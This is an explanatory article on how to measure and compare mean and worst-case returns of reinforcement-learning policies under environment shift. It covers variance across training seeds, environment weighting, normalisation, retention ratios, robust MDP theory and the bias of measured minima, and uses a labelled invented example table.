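# Mean and worst-case returns in reinforcement learning under environment shift, and how to compare them across training seeds

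## Policies, training runs and shifted test environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns to act by trial and error. At every time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights so that the agent collects more reward.

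An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a failure or a time limit. The *return* is the total reward the policy collects in one episode. Many training algorithms maximise a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less, but most test results are undiscounted totals.

A *training run* is one independent training of a method, and it produces one policy. Each run starts from a *training seed*, a number that initialises the random number generator and so determines the network's initial weights and the exploratory actions in early episodes. Running the same code with a different seed produces a different policy, sometimes a much worse one.

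Researchers call a method robust when its policies keep earning reward in environments that differ from their training environment. They base this claim about the method on a few policies tested in a few environments.

### What can shift

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025), a benchmark with over sixty simulated tasks, defines the *nominal environment* as the transition rule and reward function that the designers expected the agent to face. In practice, this is the training environment, or the range of environments if training draws from a range. A *shifted environment* is a test environment that differs from the nominal one in some stated respect. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026), a library of 17 robust learning algorithms with a common test procedure, adds delays to the usual list of possible differences.

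| What shifts | Quantity that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Where an episode begins | Another starting position or scene layout |
| Observations | What the policy receives in a given state | Sensor noise, a moved camera |
| Actions | The command that reaches the motors | Execution noise, calibration error |
| Dynamics | The state that follows from a state and an action | Friction, gravity, body mass, a push |
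| Reward | The reward for a given transition | A noisy or biased reward signal |
| Latency | The delay between sensing, deciding and acting | A command that takes effect a step late |

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, get most of these rows from one formula. They write the probability of a single step of interaction as a product:

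p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. At the start of an episode, p(s) is the initial-state distribution. A distributional shift occurs when at least one of the five mechanisms differs between the two conditions. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule change the scene at every step without causing a shift. If they start moving two cells per step, p(s′ | s, a) changes, which is a shift. The factor p(a | s, o) covers changes in how the policy runs, such as lower numerical precision, even if the learned weights are unchanged.

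The classifications differ in some places. In the formula, a is the action before any noise, so Wibowo and colleagues count motor noise as a shift in dynamics, while the other two benchmarks give it its own category. The formula has no separate factor for latency. A finished policy with frozen weights does not respond to a changed reward signal, so Chen and colleagues apply reward shifts during training and test the resulting policies in the nominal environment.

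The effect on performance depends heavily on the type of shift. In benchmark results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm) reached a return of 5,751 without noise on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut this to 901 when applied to the observations and to 3,790 when applied to the actions, though equal standard deviations need not be equally severe disturbances. The type of shift can also change which method performs better. They compared SGQN and PIE-G, two methods for learning from camera images, on robot-hand tasks. SGQN succeeded in 32 per cent of attempts and PIE-G in 60 per cent under the hardest colour changes, but SGQN succeeded in 51 per cent and PIE-G in 16 per cent under the hardest change of camera view. Researchers should therefore name the shifts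 they tested and claim robustness only to those.

### Inside and outside the training range

A test value can be new to a policy without being unusual. To separate new values from unusual ones, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built three versions of each of six simulated tasks in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The first version fixes every physical parameter at its default, the second draws each parameter at random from an interval around the default, and the third draws it from two outer intervals on either side of that one. For HalfCheetah, the default motor power is 0.90, the middle interval is 0.70 to 1.10, and the outer intervals are 0.50 to 0.70 and 1.10 to 1.30.

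If a policy trains on the middle interval, a test at power 0.83 requires only interpolation. That exact value may not have come up in training, but it comes from the same distribution as the training values. A test at 0.55 requires extrapolation, and only this test is out of distribution in the strict sense.

Averaged over the six tasks, PPO succeeded in 78.22 per cent of episodes when it trained and tested on the defaults, and in 70.57 per cent when it trained and tested on the middle intervals. Its extrapolation score of 48.37 is a geometric mean over three train-test pairs. In one pair, PPO trained on the fixed defaults and tested on the middle intervals, so the score does not isolate performance on the extreme values.

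That pair also shows that "outside" depends on how the policy trained. For a policy trained in a single fixed environment, every other value is outside the training range, so the same test can be out of distribution for one method but not for another. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, SAC (soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm) trains at normal gravity, while a variant with domain randomisation draws gravity from 0.9 to 1.1 times the normal value. Their mildest test level uses exactly 0.9 and 1.1, so only plain SAC has to extrapolate. An advantage for the variant at this level is weaker evidence of extrapolation than an advantage at 0.6 or 1.4, which they also tested.

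Counting conditions can mislead for the same reason. The humanoid-robot test in *RobustRLlib* has 31 conditions per seed. Two are nominal, six lie inside the reference training range, eighteen lie on its boundary, and five lie beyond it, such as link masses at 1.5 times normal when the range stops at 1.3. *RobustRLlib* computes its performance score for this robot from those five.

### The return array and its three sources of randomness

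A full test of several methods produces a four-way array of returns, where R(m, s, e, j) is the return of method m, trained with seed s, on test episode j in environment e. The *test grid* is the list of shifted environments. A *cell* is the average return over the test episodes of one run in one shifted environment.

Entries vary for three reasons. Training is random, so two runs of one method produce two different policies. The choice of environments adds variation, because another tester, or another random draw of friction values, would have given a different grid. And episodes differ even for a fixed policy in a fixed environment, since the starting state and any noise change from one to the next. For a single method a simple model puts these together:

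R(s, e, j) = μ + a(s) + b(e) + c(s, e) + ε(s, e, j)

The constant μ is the method's average over all possible runs and environments. The term a(s) is how much better or worse run s is across the board, b(e) is how easy environment e is, c(s, e) is the particular strength or weakness of that run in that environment, and ε is episode noise. Take S runs, E randomly drawn environments and J episodes per cell, and treat all the terms as independent with mean zero. The average of all the returns then has variance

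σ²(a)/S + σ²(b)/E + σ²(c)/(S·E) + σ²(ε)/(S·E·J)

More episodes shrink only the last term, more environments shrink the last three, and only more runs shrink the first. If the grid is fixed and the question concerns that grid alone, the b term drops out and c no longer averages away with more environments in the same way, but the first term does not change. With a single run, a(1) adds the same constant to every return, so no amount of testing can separate it from μ, and the data contain no information about how much the next run would differ from this one.

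In a hypothetical example, the true averages of a method's training runs in one fixed environment have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the episode returns of any one policy have a standard deviation of 20. A tester with one run and 20 episodes would compute a standard error of 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. With 2,000 episodes, it would be 0.45. But once variation between runs is included, the typical error in estimating the method's average is 11.0 points with 20 episodes and 10.0 with 2,000. Spreading 100 episodes over five runs reduces it to √(100/5 + 400/100), or 4.9 points.

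*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) also separates variance between runs from variance between episodes, and concludes that with ten training seeds, going from ten episodes to a hundred brings only minor gains. The share of variance from each source differs between methods and tasks. Low variance between runs does not by itself show that a method works well. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), which divides the variance among tasks, configurations, training seeds and episodes, points out that a method that fails uniformly also varies little between seeds.

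*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) showed how large the run term can get. In one experiment, ten runs of the algorithm TRPO on HalfCheetah differed only in their seeds. The experimenters split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups as if they were two methods. A t-test gave p = 0.0016, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a difference between algorithms.

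*Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives, with three training seeds each, and measures a "dependence gap" in the behaviour of the trained policies. For one objective, the gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across the three seeds, and each value was statistically significant against that run's own controls. Someone who had trained only the second policy would have found a significant gap with the opposite sign from the other two.

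Many researchers still leave out the variation between training runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple training runs in 38 of them.

### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Some of the confusion comes from the word "seed", which is used for both training and testing. Changing the training seed produces a new policy. An *evaluation seed* sets the random start of a test episode for a policy that is already trained, so changing it gives the same policy a new starting position or new noise.

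In their standard protocol, Chen and colleagues train each method with five training seeds, freeze the final policies, and run each policy for 20 episodes per condition, always with the same evaluation seed. Sharing the evaluation seed gives every policy the same starting conditions, which reduces the role of luck in the comparison. Each method's 100 episodes per condition still come from only five independent training runs.

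*Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a reporting rule that first averages episode returns within each run, then treats the training seeds as the independent units. Successive checkpoints of one run do not count as extra units because they are snapshots of the same training.

A plus-or-minus sign does not show whether a spread comes from training seeds or evaluation seeds. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) gives an accuracy of 54.17 ± 6.40 per cent for one trained language model on a set of competition mathematics problems. The spread comes from four rounds of evaluation, and the table's caption states that it is not variability across training runs. Evaluation noise should still be reported separately. *Let's Play Again* (2019) found that Atari-playing models from different seeds had quite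 different score distributions, so even the choice of which model to keep could depend on how the testers sampled them.

### An example table

The scores below are invented. They compare a baseline and a candidate method on a simulated running robot. Each method is trained with five seeds and tested on a grid of four shifted environments, all outside the training range. Each cell is an average over 20 episodes.

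| Method | Training seed | Low friction | High friction | Heavy torso | Weak motors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 1 | 70 | 62 | 55 | 41 |
| Baseline | 2 | 68 | 60 | 57 | 39 |
| Baseline | 3 | 72 | 64 | 54 | 42 |
| Baseline | 4 | 69 | 61 | 56 | 38 |
| Baseline | 5 | 71 | 63 | 53 | 41 |
| Candidate | 1 | 80 | 74 | 66 | 52 |
| Candidate | 2 | 79 | 72 | 68 | 49 |
| Candidate | 3 | 82 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
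| Candidate | 4 | 78 | 73 | 67 | 50 |
| Candidate | 5 | 66 | 58 | 12 | 60 |

The numbers are normalised scores, which put returns on a common scale. With R̄ for the average return in a cell, the formula that Chen and colleagues use is

score = 100 · (R̄ − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are fixed reference returns for the task. For HalfCheetah they take −280.18, the return of a random policy, and 12,135, that of an expert, so a score of 70 would correspond to a return of about 8,410. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100.

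Normalisation does not make the columns fully comparable. A heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses, and the reward includes a penalty for energy use, so the return can change even if the robot walks just as far. Packer and colleagues measured success rates instead of returns partly for this reason. The problem is smaller within a column because both methods are scored with the same reward function.

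Five runs per method is also a small number. *SoK* recommends at least five, but *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that five is too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and that even 30 can be too few when the distribution of performance is heavily skewed.

The candidate scores higher in 17 of the 20 comparisons matched by seed number and environment. Its fifth run drops to 12 with the heavy torso, but with weak motors it has the highest score of all ten runs. Which of the two methods is more robust?

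## Mean return over shifted environments

The usual answer to that question is an average. The *mean shifted return* of a method is the weighted average of its cells over the test grid, averaged again over its training runs:

M(m) = (1/S) · Σ_s Σ_e w(e) · C(m, s, e)

Here C(m, s, e) is the cell for method m, run s and environment e, and S is the number of runs. The weights w(e) are zero or positive and add up to one. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) uses the same form to combine results from different tasks.

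### From episodes to one number

The calculation has three steps. The tester first averages the episodes in each cell, then takes the weighted average of each run's cells, which gives one seed-level score per run, and finally averages the seed-level scores. With equal weights, the example table gives:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean shifted return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
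| Baseline | 57.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Candidate | 68.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 49.0 | 64.0 |

The candidate gains 7.2 points.

If every cell holds the same number of episodes, averaging all 400 episodes of a method at once gives the same result. The order of the steps is still worth keeping because the second step produces the seed-level scores required for any comparison across runs, and because measures that involve a minimum depend on the order.

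When environments have different numbers of episodes, a single average over all episodes also weights each environment by its episode count. Suppose the tester runs 100 episodes per policy with the heavy torso and 20 in each other environment, and the cell averages stay the same. The heavy torso gets 62.5 per cent of the weight, and the gain falls to 3.9. Missing cells can also distort the comparison. If the simulator crashed during the candidate's fifth run with the heavy torso and the tester left that cell out, the run's score would rise from 49.0 to 61.3 and the gain from 7.2 to 9.7.

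### What the weights claim

Averaging over runs within each environment shows where the 7.2 points come from.

| | Low friction | High friction | Heavy torso | Weak motors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 70.0 | 62.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Candidate | 77.0 | 70.4 | 55.6 | 53.0 |
| Gain | 7.0 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 12.8 |

The overall gain is the weighted average of the four numbers in the last row, so it is positive under any weights but can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 12.8. With 70 per cent of the weight on the heavy torso and 10 per cent on each of the other environments, the gain is 3.2. With 70 per cent on weak motors instead, it is 10.6.

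If the weights are the probabilities of meeting each environment in use, the mean shifted return estimates the average return in use. For example, if robots carry loads most of the day, the heavy-torso environment should get most of the weight. Weights can also express importance, such as when a rare condition is especially damaging, but the mean then no longer estimates average return in use. Using equal weights assumes that all listed conditions matter equally and that unlisted ones don't matter.

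When two methods have different strengths, the weights can decide which one ranks first. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, warns that an algorithm may come out best only because the weighting favoured it.

### Near-duplicate settings

Testers often set weights unintentionally when they choose how many settings to include for each kind of shift. Suppose the tester replaces the single heavy torso with five slightly different ones, and each policy earns the same return in all five. The grid now has eight settings. If each gets equal weight, the baseline averages 55.9 and the candidate 59.8, so the gain drops from 7.2 to 3.9 even though the extra settings add no information about either method.

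The simplest remedy is to average within each shift factor first and then across factors. The five torso settings are then averaged into one number, and the gain is 7.2 again. This requires deciding what counts as one factor. The calculation above treats low and high friction as separate factors, but they are two values of the same physical parameter. Merging them leaves three factors and lowers the gain to 7.0.

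Jordan and colleagues describe the same problem for whole benchmarks, where a domain that appears in many slight variants outweighs one that appears once. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) turn it into a formal requirement that adding a redundant copy of a task should not change the ratings, which uniform averaging fails to meet.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which derives the environment weights from a game. In its simplest form, one player picks a method to maximise the score, the other picks an environment to minimise it, and the second player's equilibrium strategy supplies the weights. If there are several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Copies of an environment give the second player no new options, so adding them cannot change the ratings. When Balduzzi and colleagues reweighted published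 Atari results this way, human players tied with the best programs, which undercut claims of superhuman performance.

When this game is applied to the column averages above, the first player always picks the candidate, because it scores higher in every environment. The second player responds with weak motors, where the candidate scores lowest. All the weight falls on that environment, and the gain becomes 12.8. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises Nash averaging for this tendency to assess agents on only a few tasks when results for many more are available. It also objects to the requirement that copies be ignored, because testers then cannot mark a task as important by repeating it.

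That objection has some merit, but a tester who wants the heavy torso to count five times can assign it a weight of five, which readers can see and dispute. Repeating the setting has the same effect but hides that choice in the design of the grid.

On the other side, *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that ignoring copies lets testers include all their data without pruning it first. Exact copies are rare in practice, though. Settings such as 1.3 and 1.4 times normal gravity are similar but not identical. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) handles such cases by having the benchmark's designer define a distance between tasks, which is then used to calculate weights that nearby tasks share. The designer still has to judge how similar the tasks are, but no longer has to choose each weight.

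### Putting returns on a common scale

Averages across different tasks also need a common unit. HalfCheetah returns can exceed 10,000, while one of the maze tasks in *RobustRLlib* counts the goals reached in 300 steps and has an upper reference of 5.5. Chen and colleagues apply the normalisation formula given with the example table, and they fix R_min and R_max per task for all methods, seeds and shifts. The difference between methods A and B on one task is then

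score(A) − score(B) = 100 · (R̄(A) − R̄(B)) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min cancels, and both differences have the same denominator, so the method with the higher return always has the higher score.

The width of a task's reference range also affects its weight in the mean. One score point corresponds to about 124 units of return on HalfCheetah, 33 on the one-legged Hopper and 3.5 on a lunar-landing task. Halving a task's reference range would double its influence on every comparison of averages.

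A score of 100 also means different things on different tasks. On HalfCheetah it is the return of an expert policy, on a car-racing task it is the return at which the task counts as solved, and on the lunar lander it is the return of IQL in the nominal environment. IQL is a standard algorithm that learns from recorded data, and it is one of the methods being compared. Equal scores on two tasks therefore need not reflect equal skill.

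The references should be the same for every method. Even then, if returns are divided by those of a reference algorithm and the ratios are averaged, the choice of reference can change how the methods rank. Suppose method A earns 20 in one environment and 10 in another, while method B earns 10 and 20. Dividing by A's returns gives A an average ratio of 1 and B an average of (0.5 + 2)/2, or 1.25, so B appears better. Dividing by B's returns gives A 1.25 and B 1, so A appears better. Jordan and colleagues call this a critical flaw of averaged ratios. Geometric means remove this particular problem and give a tie in the example under either reference.

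Ratios also depend on where zero lies. A gain of 0.5 points doubles a score of 0.5 but raises a score of 1,000.5 by only about 0.05%. Rescaling scores between fixed lower and upper references removes that dependence. However, this still assumes that every additional point is equally hard to earn, which is doubtful for a game in which the score jumps at the end of each level.

Jordan and colleagues therefore propose *performance percentiles*. A run's percentile is the share of training runs, drawn from a weighted mix of the compared algorithms, that earn the same return or less. This scale reflects how hard each return is to reach, but it changes when the set of algorithms changes, and it requires a good estimate of the whole distribution of returns. Their pole-balancing example uses 10,000 trials per algorithm, far more than the five runs typical of robustness tests.

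Fixed references also don't adjust for how much a shift lowers the best achievable return. With weak motors, even the best possible policy may score well below 100, so the candidate's average of 53.0 in that column partly reflects the weak motors.

### Retention ratios

Some studies divide the shifted return by the nominal return of the same policy:

retention = 100 · shifted return / nominal return

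A policy whose return falls from 100 in the nominal environment to 60 in the shifted one retains 60 per cent, and a policy that falls from 70 to 56 retains 80 per cent. Ranking by retention puts the second policy ahead because its nominal return is lower, even though the first earns more in the shifted environment. Retention in effect gives each policy its own upper reference, which shared references are meant to prevent.

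*Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) introduces HTC², a method that rewards a policy during training for reaching futures that its learned model does not yet represent well. The paper tests the robustness of policies trained on three simulated robot tasks by changing gravity, friction, mass or damping, one at a time. On average over the twelve combinations of task and change, HTC² retains 82.3 per cent of its nominal return, and RIDE, an earlier exploration method, retains 80.6 per cent.

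On the walking task with doubled damping, HTC² has the lowest retention of the four methods tested, at 97.7 per cent, and RIDE has the highest, at 101.7 per cent. The average nominal returns were 827.0 for HTC² and 717.9 for RIDE. Multiplying each nominal return by its retention gives shifted returns of roughly 808 for HTC² and 730 for RIDE, so HTC² has the higher shifted return despite ranking last by retention. These products are approximate because the nominal averages come from five seeds and the retention figures from four.

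The retention averages also depend on the weight given to each test. HTC² retains more than RIDE under changes of gravity and mass, but less under changes of friction and damping. If each friction test counted three times, RIDE would lead by 85.4 to 84.2. The same approximate multiplication for all twelve tests gives average shifted returns of about 651 for HTC² and 593 for RIDE. With triple weight on friction, HTC² still leads by about 670 to 629, so the change in weights reverses the ranking by retention but not by return.

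Retention is meaningless when returns are negative. One reaching task in *RobustRLlib* scores a policy by the negative of its distance from the goal. A policy whose return falls from −1 to −2 is twice as far from the goal, but its retention is 200 per cent.

Retention is more useful for comparing several shifts applied to one policy, because the denominator is then the same for every shift. Chen and colleagues use it this way for a robot-control model that takes camera images and language instructions as input. At the strongest levels tested, the model kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under changed gravity but only 0.33 under image blur. These results still depend on how strong the tester made each disturbance.

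### RobustRLlib's averages

Chen and colleagues' main comparison covers 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 designed for robustness. Eight learn *online*, by interacting with a simulator, and twelve learn *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded data. The comparison includes 220 shifted settings, 110 for each group, and follows the standard protocol of five training seeds per method and 20 episodes per setting.

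Each method's score is an average taken first over the settings within each shift factor, then over the factors within each task, and then over the tasks with equal weight. The result differs from a plain average over all settings. Three locomotion tasks, which appear in both the online and the offline grid, account for 144 of the 220 settings, or 65 per cent. With equal task weights, they account for half of each method's score, because they are three of its six tasks. If the four task families (locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control) had equal weight, locomotion would account for a quarter.

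Individual settings therefore have different weights. HalfCheetah has three factors with eight settings each, so each setting contributes 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/8, or 1/144, of a method's score. The online reaching task has two factors with four settings each, so each setting contributes 1/48, three times as much.

By a count of the published settings, 212 of the grid's 220 change the physics, through gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction or wind. The other eight alter the policy's actions, and none add noise to its observations. The average over these settings therefore does not test the observation noise that several of the 14 robust methods were designed for, and it gives little guidance to a user who expects faulty sensors. In a separate test on Hopper that does include observation noise, the leading online method depends on the shift. DR-SAC, the variant of SAC with domain randomisation,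 leads under changed dynamics and delayed execution. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that distorts its observations, leads under disturbed observations and actions.

Chen and colleagues also sort the settings into four levels by distance from nominal. The robust methods as a group score higher than the standard ones at all four levels, by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 points at the most severe. Both groups score lower as the shifts grow.

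The levels use different severity scales for different tasks. The most severe level for the locomotion robots multiplies motor strength by 0.6 or 1.4, while the mildest level for the offline maze task already multiplies it by 0.4.

The 10.3 and 5.1 points are also differences between two groups of algorithms, so they do not isolate the effect of adding a robustness technique. An appendix compares each robust method with the algorithm it was built on, where there is a match, and separately compares each family of robust methods with the average of all six standard algorithms.

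| Family of robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Methods with a matching base | Gain over the six standard algorithms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 | 3 | +9.5 |
| Online, varied training environment | +6.6 | 2 | +9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 | 1 | +2.9 |
| Offline, changed training data | −0.1 | 1 | +7.6 |
| Offline, generative model of the dynamics | +2.5 | 3 | +9.8 |

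The difference is clearest in the generative family, whose three methods all build on IQL, which is already strong on these tasks. Adding the generative model gains 2.5 points, and most of the family's 9.8-point lead over the standard group comes from starting with IQL. For the last two families, the 95 per cent intervals around the gain over the base algorithm include zero.

Even the comparison with the base algorithm does not always hold training length equal. Two of the three methods in the first row, ATLA and ATLA-SA, train for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm, PPO, trains for 2 million, so some of the 5.5 points may come from the longer training. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets because the original ATLA experiments used them.

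The main grid changes one factor at a time, so its averages don't include combined shifts. When Chen and colleagues combined several shifts on Hopper and on a robot-arm task, the strongest online and offline robust methods both fell below half of their nominal scores, and scores were lower than under any of the individual shifts.

On average across these tasks and mostly physical shifts, the robust group had a higher return than the standard group. This does not establish that a robust method is better in its worst environment or that every training run benefits. The paper introduces robust reinforcement learning as the search for a policy with a high return in the worst environment of a set, but its text and tables, including the appendices, give no worst-case returns or scores for individual seeds. An average gain of 5.1 points over five runs could come from a gain of 5.1 in every run,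 or from gains of 12 in four runs and a loss of 22.5 in the fifth.

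## Worst-case return and the order of averaging

The idea of judging a policy by its worst environment comes from the theory of *robust Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, with states, actions, rewards and a probability for every transition between states. In practice, these probabilities are estimates from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy may be very sensitive to errors in the estimates.

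The robust version replaces the single estimate with an *uncertainty set* P, a set of transition rules that might be the true one. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, defines the value of a policy as its lowest expected return over that set, and looks for the policy with the highest such value:

max_π min_{p ∈ P} V(π, p)

Here V(π, p) is the expected return of policy π under transition rule p. The theory discounts later rewards when episodes have no fixed end, but the same idea applies to undiscounted returns.

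If the set contains the true transition rule, the policy's expected return cannot be lower than its worst-case value. This guarantee therefore depends on how the set is chosen. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses past observations to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then maximises the worst-case performance over that region. For each state and action, Iyengar builds a set of all the distributions within a certain relative entropy of the estimated one. For a given confidence level, the permitted relative entropy is inversely proportional to the number of observations, so more data give a smaller set. Designers of robustness benchmarks usually choose the set directly, as ranges of friction or mass, and the worst-case value gives no guarantee for environments outside those ranges.

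### Fixed environments and step-by-step adversaries

The minimum has two versions. In the *static* model, the environment stays the same throughout an episode. In the *dynamic* model, an adversary can choose a new transition rule at every step, after the policy has chosen its action.

Suppose a robot crosses two stretches of floor. With low friction it earns a reward of 10 on the first stretch and 40 on the second, and with high friction it earns 40 and then 10. Either friction value, held fixed, gives a return of 50, so the static worst case is 50. An adversary that switches from low to high friction between the stretches cuts the return to 20, which is the dynamic worst case. The dynamic worst case is never higher than the static one, because the adversary can always leave the environment unchanged.

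Iyengar proves that the two worst cases are equal if the policy is stationary and the uncertainty set is *rectangular*. A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state. In a rectangular set, the transition probabilities chosen for one state and action do not restrict the choice for any other, so a fixed transition rule can combine the worst probabilities for every state. In the example, a rectangular set would also contain a floor with low friction on the first stretch and high friction on the second, so the static worst case would be 20 as well. But if friction is a single number for the whole floor, the set isn't rectangular and the two worst cases can differ.

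Rectangularity also lets an algorithm find the best policy one state at a time, through the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ P(s, a)} E_p[r(s, a, s′) + λ · V(s′)]

where λ is the discount factor and P(s, a) is the set of possible distributions of the next state. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, note that most recent work on deep robust reinforcement learning builds on the dynamic model, even though users are often more interested in environments that stay fixed during an episode.

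The appropriate model depends on how fast the environment changes. Iyengar compares two routing problems with uncertain delays. Road conditions may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, so the dynamic model is reasonable. A data network operates much faster, and its delays may stay the same while a packet passes through, so the dynamic model may be too pessimistic.

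Each cell of a test grid averages episodes in a single unchanging environment, so the cells belong to the static model. A worst-case return measured against a trained adversary is a different quantity and should be labeled separately.

### What the minimum over a grid can establish

Testers cannot try every friction value in a continuous range, so they take the minimum over a finite grid G. Every environment in G also belongs to P, which gives

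min_{e ∈ G} V(π, e) ≥ min_{e ∈ P} V(π, e)

Apart from estimation error, the worst case on the grid is an upper bound on the true worst case, because adding grid points can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose a policy earns 60 at friction 0.4 and 58 at friction 0.6, but only 15 at 0.5, where its gait fails. A grid with steps of 0.2 skips 0.5 and gives a worst case of 58.

Testers could bound the error if they knew how quickly the return can change with friction. If it changes by at most L points per unit of friction, then between two grid points a distance h apart, it cannot fall more than L·h/2 below the lower of the two measured values. But testers rarely know L for a neural-network policy, and a walking robot's return can drop sharply at the friction level where the robot starts to fall over.

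### Three worst-case returns

When a test has several training runs, the tester must also choose whether to average over runs before or after taking the minimum over environments. If C(m, s, e) again stands for the cell of method m, run s and environment e, worst-case return has three natural definitions.

The *lowest environment average* takes each environment's average over the runs and reports the lowest of these:

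W_env(m) = min_e (1/S) · Σ_s C(m, s, e)

The *average run minimum* takes the lowest cell of each run and averages these minima:

W_run(m) = (1/S) · Σ_s min_e C(m, s, e)

The *lowest cell* is the minimum over all runs and environments:

W_cell(m) = min_{s, e} C(m, s, e)

In the example table, the three definitions give very different comparisons.

| | Lowest environment average | Average run minimum | Lowest cell |
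|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 40.2 | 40.2 | 38 |
| Candidate | 53.0 | 43.4 | 12 |
| Candidate's advantage | +12.8 | +3.2 | −26 |

All five baseline runs score lowest with weak motors, as do the candidate's first four runs. The candidate's fifth run scores lowest with the heavy torso, at 12. If the tester averages over runs first, the candidate's other four runs bring its heavy-torso average up to 55.6, so its worst environment is weak motors, at 53.0. The fifth run raises that weak-motor average because it scores 60 there. If the tester takes each run's minimum first, the candidate's minimums are 52, 49, 54, 50 and 12, which average 43.4.

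The average run minimum can never exceed the lowest environment average. For any run s and any environment f, the run's minimum is at most its score in f:

min_e C(m, s, e) ≤ C(m, s, f)

Averaging both sides over the runs gives

W_run(m) ≤ (1/S) · Σ_s C(m, s, f)

This holds for every environment f, including the one with the lowest average, so W_run(m) ≤ W_env(m). The two are equal exactly when at least one environment is a worst environment for every run, as weak motors are for the baseline. The lowest cell is never above W_run(m), since an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. It equals W_run(m) only if every run has the same minimum.

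The gap between W_env and W_run therefore measures how much the hardest environment varies between runs. It is zero for the baseline and 9.6 points for the candidate. A method whose runs each fail in a different environment can have a high W_env even though none of its policies is reliable everywhere. For example, if one run scores 0 and 100 in two environments and another scores 100 and 0, both environment averages are 50, but each policy scores 0 in one environment.

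Each definition fits a different way of using the method. W_run is for someone who trains one policy and deploys it wherever it is needed, because it estimates how an average policy does in its own worst environment. It is also the closest of the three to the robust Markov decision process, where the minimum applies to a single policy. W_env is for someone who keeps all five policies and picks one at random before each episode, because the expected return in each environment is then the average over the runs. Computing W_env also shows which environment is hardest for the method overall.

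The lowest cell is the worst result observed, and it tends to fall as the number of runs grows. If one run in ten fails badly, five runs have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one failure, and fifty runs have a chance of over 99 per cent. Comparing the lowest cells of two methods is therefore fair only if both were tested with the same number of runs and environments. Averages of the worst few outcomes, such as conditional value at risk, depend less on a single result.

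A tester could also take the minimum over individual episodes before averaging. This gives even lower values, but they no longer measure expected return, and they depend on how many episodes each cell contains.

### Why a measured minimum is too low

Episode noise is as likely to raise a measured mean as to lower it, at least if the noise is symmetric. But it makes the measured minimum too low on average, because the environment with the lowest measured return is often one where noise lowered the return.

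The proof is the same as the one above, with repetitions of the whole test in place of training runs. In each repetition, the lowest measured return is at most the measured return in each environment. Averaging over many repetitions shows that the expected lowest measured return is at most the true return in every environment, and therefore at most the lowest true return.

The bias is easiest to calculate when all environments are equally hard. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed with the same standard error, the expected minimum is below the true value by that standard error times a factor that depends only on the number of environments.

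| Environments | Bias in standard errors | Bias with a standard error of 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | −1.03 | −21 |
| 10 | −1.54 | −31 |
| 100 | −2.51 | −50 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | −65 |

A policy with a true return of 100 in each of ten environments would have an expected measured worst case of about 69. With 100 environments, it would be about 50, although the policy is no worse.

The bias is smaller when one environment is clearly the hardest. If two environments have true returns of 50 and 60, each measured with a standard error of 10, the expected minimum of the measured returns is 48.0, which is 2.0 too low. If both true returns were 50, it would be 5.6 too low. Errors shared between environments also reduce the bias, because they move all the measured returns together. Such errors can arise when every environment uses the same evaluation seeds.

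A finer grid can find bad environments that a coarse grid misses, which brings the minimum closer to the true worst case, but it also makes it more likely that some measurement will be low by chance. These effects do not cancel predictably, and the minimum from a noisy test on a coarse grid may be too high or too low.

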